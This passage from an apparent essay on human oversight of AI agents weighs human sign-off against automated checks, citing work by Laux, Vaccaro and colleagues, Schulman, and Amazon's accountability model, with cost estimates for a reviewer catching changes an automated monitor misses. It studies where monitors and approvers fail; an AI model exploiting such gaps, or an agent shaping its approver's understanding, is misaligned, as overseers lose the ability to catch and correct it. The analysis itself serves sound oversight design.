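Fifteen minutes will not help the engineer much if she spends them reading results from the agent's own tests, so another team should write the tests. Mitchell and colleagues also want to separate the overseer from anyone who benefits when the AI's output is approved. The engineer should therefore not report to the manager whose bonus depends on the number of releases.

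For larger decisions, an organisation can bring in outsiders and could give them the power to block a release, which the assessors embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI don't have. But outsiders with that power could also hold up good projects, and companies would have more reason to pressure them. Formal independence is not enough either, since the Nimrod's independent adviser approved the safety case without reading the reports.

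In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Johann Laux assumes that overseers will fail in such ways. His model is democracy, which limits terms of office, divides powers and lets courts review decisions so that it does not have to rely on officials being wise or honest. Laux argues that institutions should treat the people who oversee AI with the same distrust, because they may be incompetent or have bad incentives. His proposed principles include requiring overseers to justify their decisions, limiting their terms and having them decide collectively.

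The company could assign reviewers at random, replace them every few months and let a second team reopen any approval. It could also require a written reason for approvals as well as rejections, so that approving is no longer easier than rejecting. Laux argues from political theory and doesn't show how much such rules would raise a detection rate. The rules also take time to follow. Distrust of reviewers can also go too far. Mitchell and colleagues warn that collecting data on reviewers' behaviour can turn into workplace surveillance, and that people learn to satisfy whatever the employer measures.

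### When a person makes the decision worse

Even a careful reviewer can make an AI's decisions worse by overruling it when it is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

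The outcome depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations over people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One group of researchers used the same interface for two tasks and got both results:

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
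| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Showing them explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023. AI has improved a lot since then, so it is probably better than the reviewer in more cases now. The experiments are strong evidence against adding a person by default to a decision that AI makes better. They are weaker evidence against the duty engineer's check, because average accuracy gives a rare disaster no more weight than a trivial slip, and she may know things that the agent doesn't. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the work between human and AI in advance, as the redesigned arrangement does,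 and their small average gain was not statistically significant.

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argued in June 2026 that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard" (The Next Web, *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*). Brandwine compares approvers to hospital staff who respond to every alarm on their first day but stop after enough false ones. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) describes the company's alternative, "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity and narrow permissions, automated safeguards limit its actions, and a log records whom it acted for. If Brandwine's agent writes a script that causes an outage, Brandwine is responsible for it.

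Other companies are moving the same way. Anthropic has made an automated check the default in Claude Code, and a Google Cloud executive described a shift in cyber defence to AI-led work that humans oversee. IBM has warned that putting humans in the loop can amount to "liability laundering". Hembree points out that Amazon has a commercial interest in the argument, because customers can run far more agents if nobody has to approve each step. Amazon's own record is also mixed, since Fortune reported in March on outages of its shopping site linked to inaccurate advice from an AI agent (Roytburg, 2026). Still, Brandwine's description of approvers fits what Anthropic's testers did.

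### What the signature adds

The company should keep the signature only if the engineer catches enough harmful changes that other checks miss to justify her time. Suppose it installs an automated check that blocks 89% of the harmful changes among the 50 consequential ones, as auto mode did with Anthropic's planted commands. The remaining 11% would cost about €1,730 a day. Anthropic's testers stopped only about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed. If the engineer did no better, she would save the company about €90 a day, while her six hours cost €360. In that case, the company should drop the signature and give her more useful work.

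The reviewer's work would pay for itself if she caught at least 21% of the errors that the automated check missed. If she caught 60% because she had information the software lacked, she would save more than €1,000 a day. The company can measure her detection rate by giving her planted errors that have already passed the automated check. Her rate on all errors would be misleading, since the automated check would have stopped many of them without her.

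The HLER researchers built their system around human decisions, but they similarly accept that full automation is sometimes best. Their mathematical model divides a person's time between particular decision points and general supervision of the work. A decision point should get no time if the AI produces few candidate outputs there and reviewing them achieves little compared with general supervision.

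This calculation doesn't settle every case. Laux distinguishes a human who corrects a decision from one whose involvement is part of what makes the decision valid. A judge who sentences a defendant is the second kind, so a court can't decide whether to keep a human judge by counting the mistakes she catches.

### Who sets the limits?

Removing the human signature can close the loop completely. If one AI system proposes changes, another rates and tests them, and a third blocks the dangerous ones, nobody at the company performs any of the five functions. An engineer who had to sign off might at least have noticed something odd.

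People therefore need to do different work, such as deciding what the agent may never do, choosing the tests, and planting errors to see whether the automated check catches them. They also need to be able to switch the agent off. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people watch patterns over many decisions and redesign the system when it drifts. Dropping human sign-off is defensible if the company moves the effort from real-time to systemic oversight, but not if it only saves the reviewer's salary.

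Amazon's version of accountability needs the same condition. A manager with 50 agents that each make 200 changes a day would answer for 10,000 changes a day. That is reasonable if she chose the agents' permissions and could have narrowed them. If another department set the permissions and she only started the agents, she is again in a moral crumple zone, and she cannot even reject individual changes.

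Limits can also loosen over time. After a few months without problems, a manager may let the agent change payment systems too. One safeguard, similar to Laux's limited mandates, would be to have every permission expire after three months unless someone outside the team renews it based on new test results. That renewal could also become a ritual, but it happens four times a year instead of 200 times a day, so the company has time to do it properly.

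Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who expect better-aligned AI to make all this unnecessary are relying on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They also argue that a system flexible enough to serve users with conflicting needs will always make some mistakes.

### A quiz before approval

In *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman proposes keeping people in charge of the most important decisions even if AI becomes better than humans at nearly every job. He suggests building AI systems that ask for human approval before any consequential action, such as a large payment or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits, not just click "OK". The AI itself would enforce this rule, and might have to teach her the background and then quiz her.

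This proposal addresses the approver's ignorance more directly than most remedies do. But if the AI both teaches the lesson and writes the quiz, the quiz can only test whether she has learned the AI's account. The duty engineer could name every test the agent ran without learning that none of them touched the customer records. Someone else would have to write at least some of the questions. The lessons would also take time, so the proposal works only if few actions count as consequential.

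Schulman expects strong pressure to abandon such a rule because it slows things down. If a project has 30 stages and each waits a day for approval, a rival that skips the approvals finishes a month earlier. The pressure is already visible in a November 2026 remark reported in *'Get the foundation right'* (Moore, 2026). Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" and urged companies to be bold. A company can relieve some of the pressure by requiring approval for fewer decisions, as in the redesigned arrangement, where 150 of the 200 changes no longer wait for anyone. For the decisions that still need approval, a company that takes its time is at a disadvantage unless its competitors have to do the same, which probably requires a law.

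Yet Schulman considers regulation the most serious weakness of the proposal. Once regulators are involved, every profession has a reason to lobby for a rule that keeps AI out of its work. Schulman's example is the New York subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. A law that only requires a human to be present encourages such lobbying. Unnecessary jobs would be harder to protect if the law required companies to show which errors their approvers catch that the automated checks miss.
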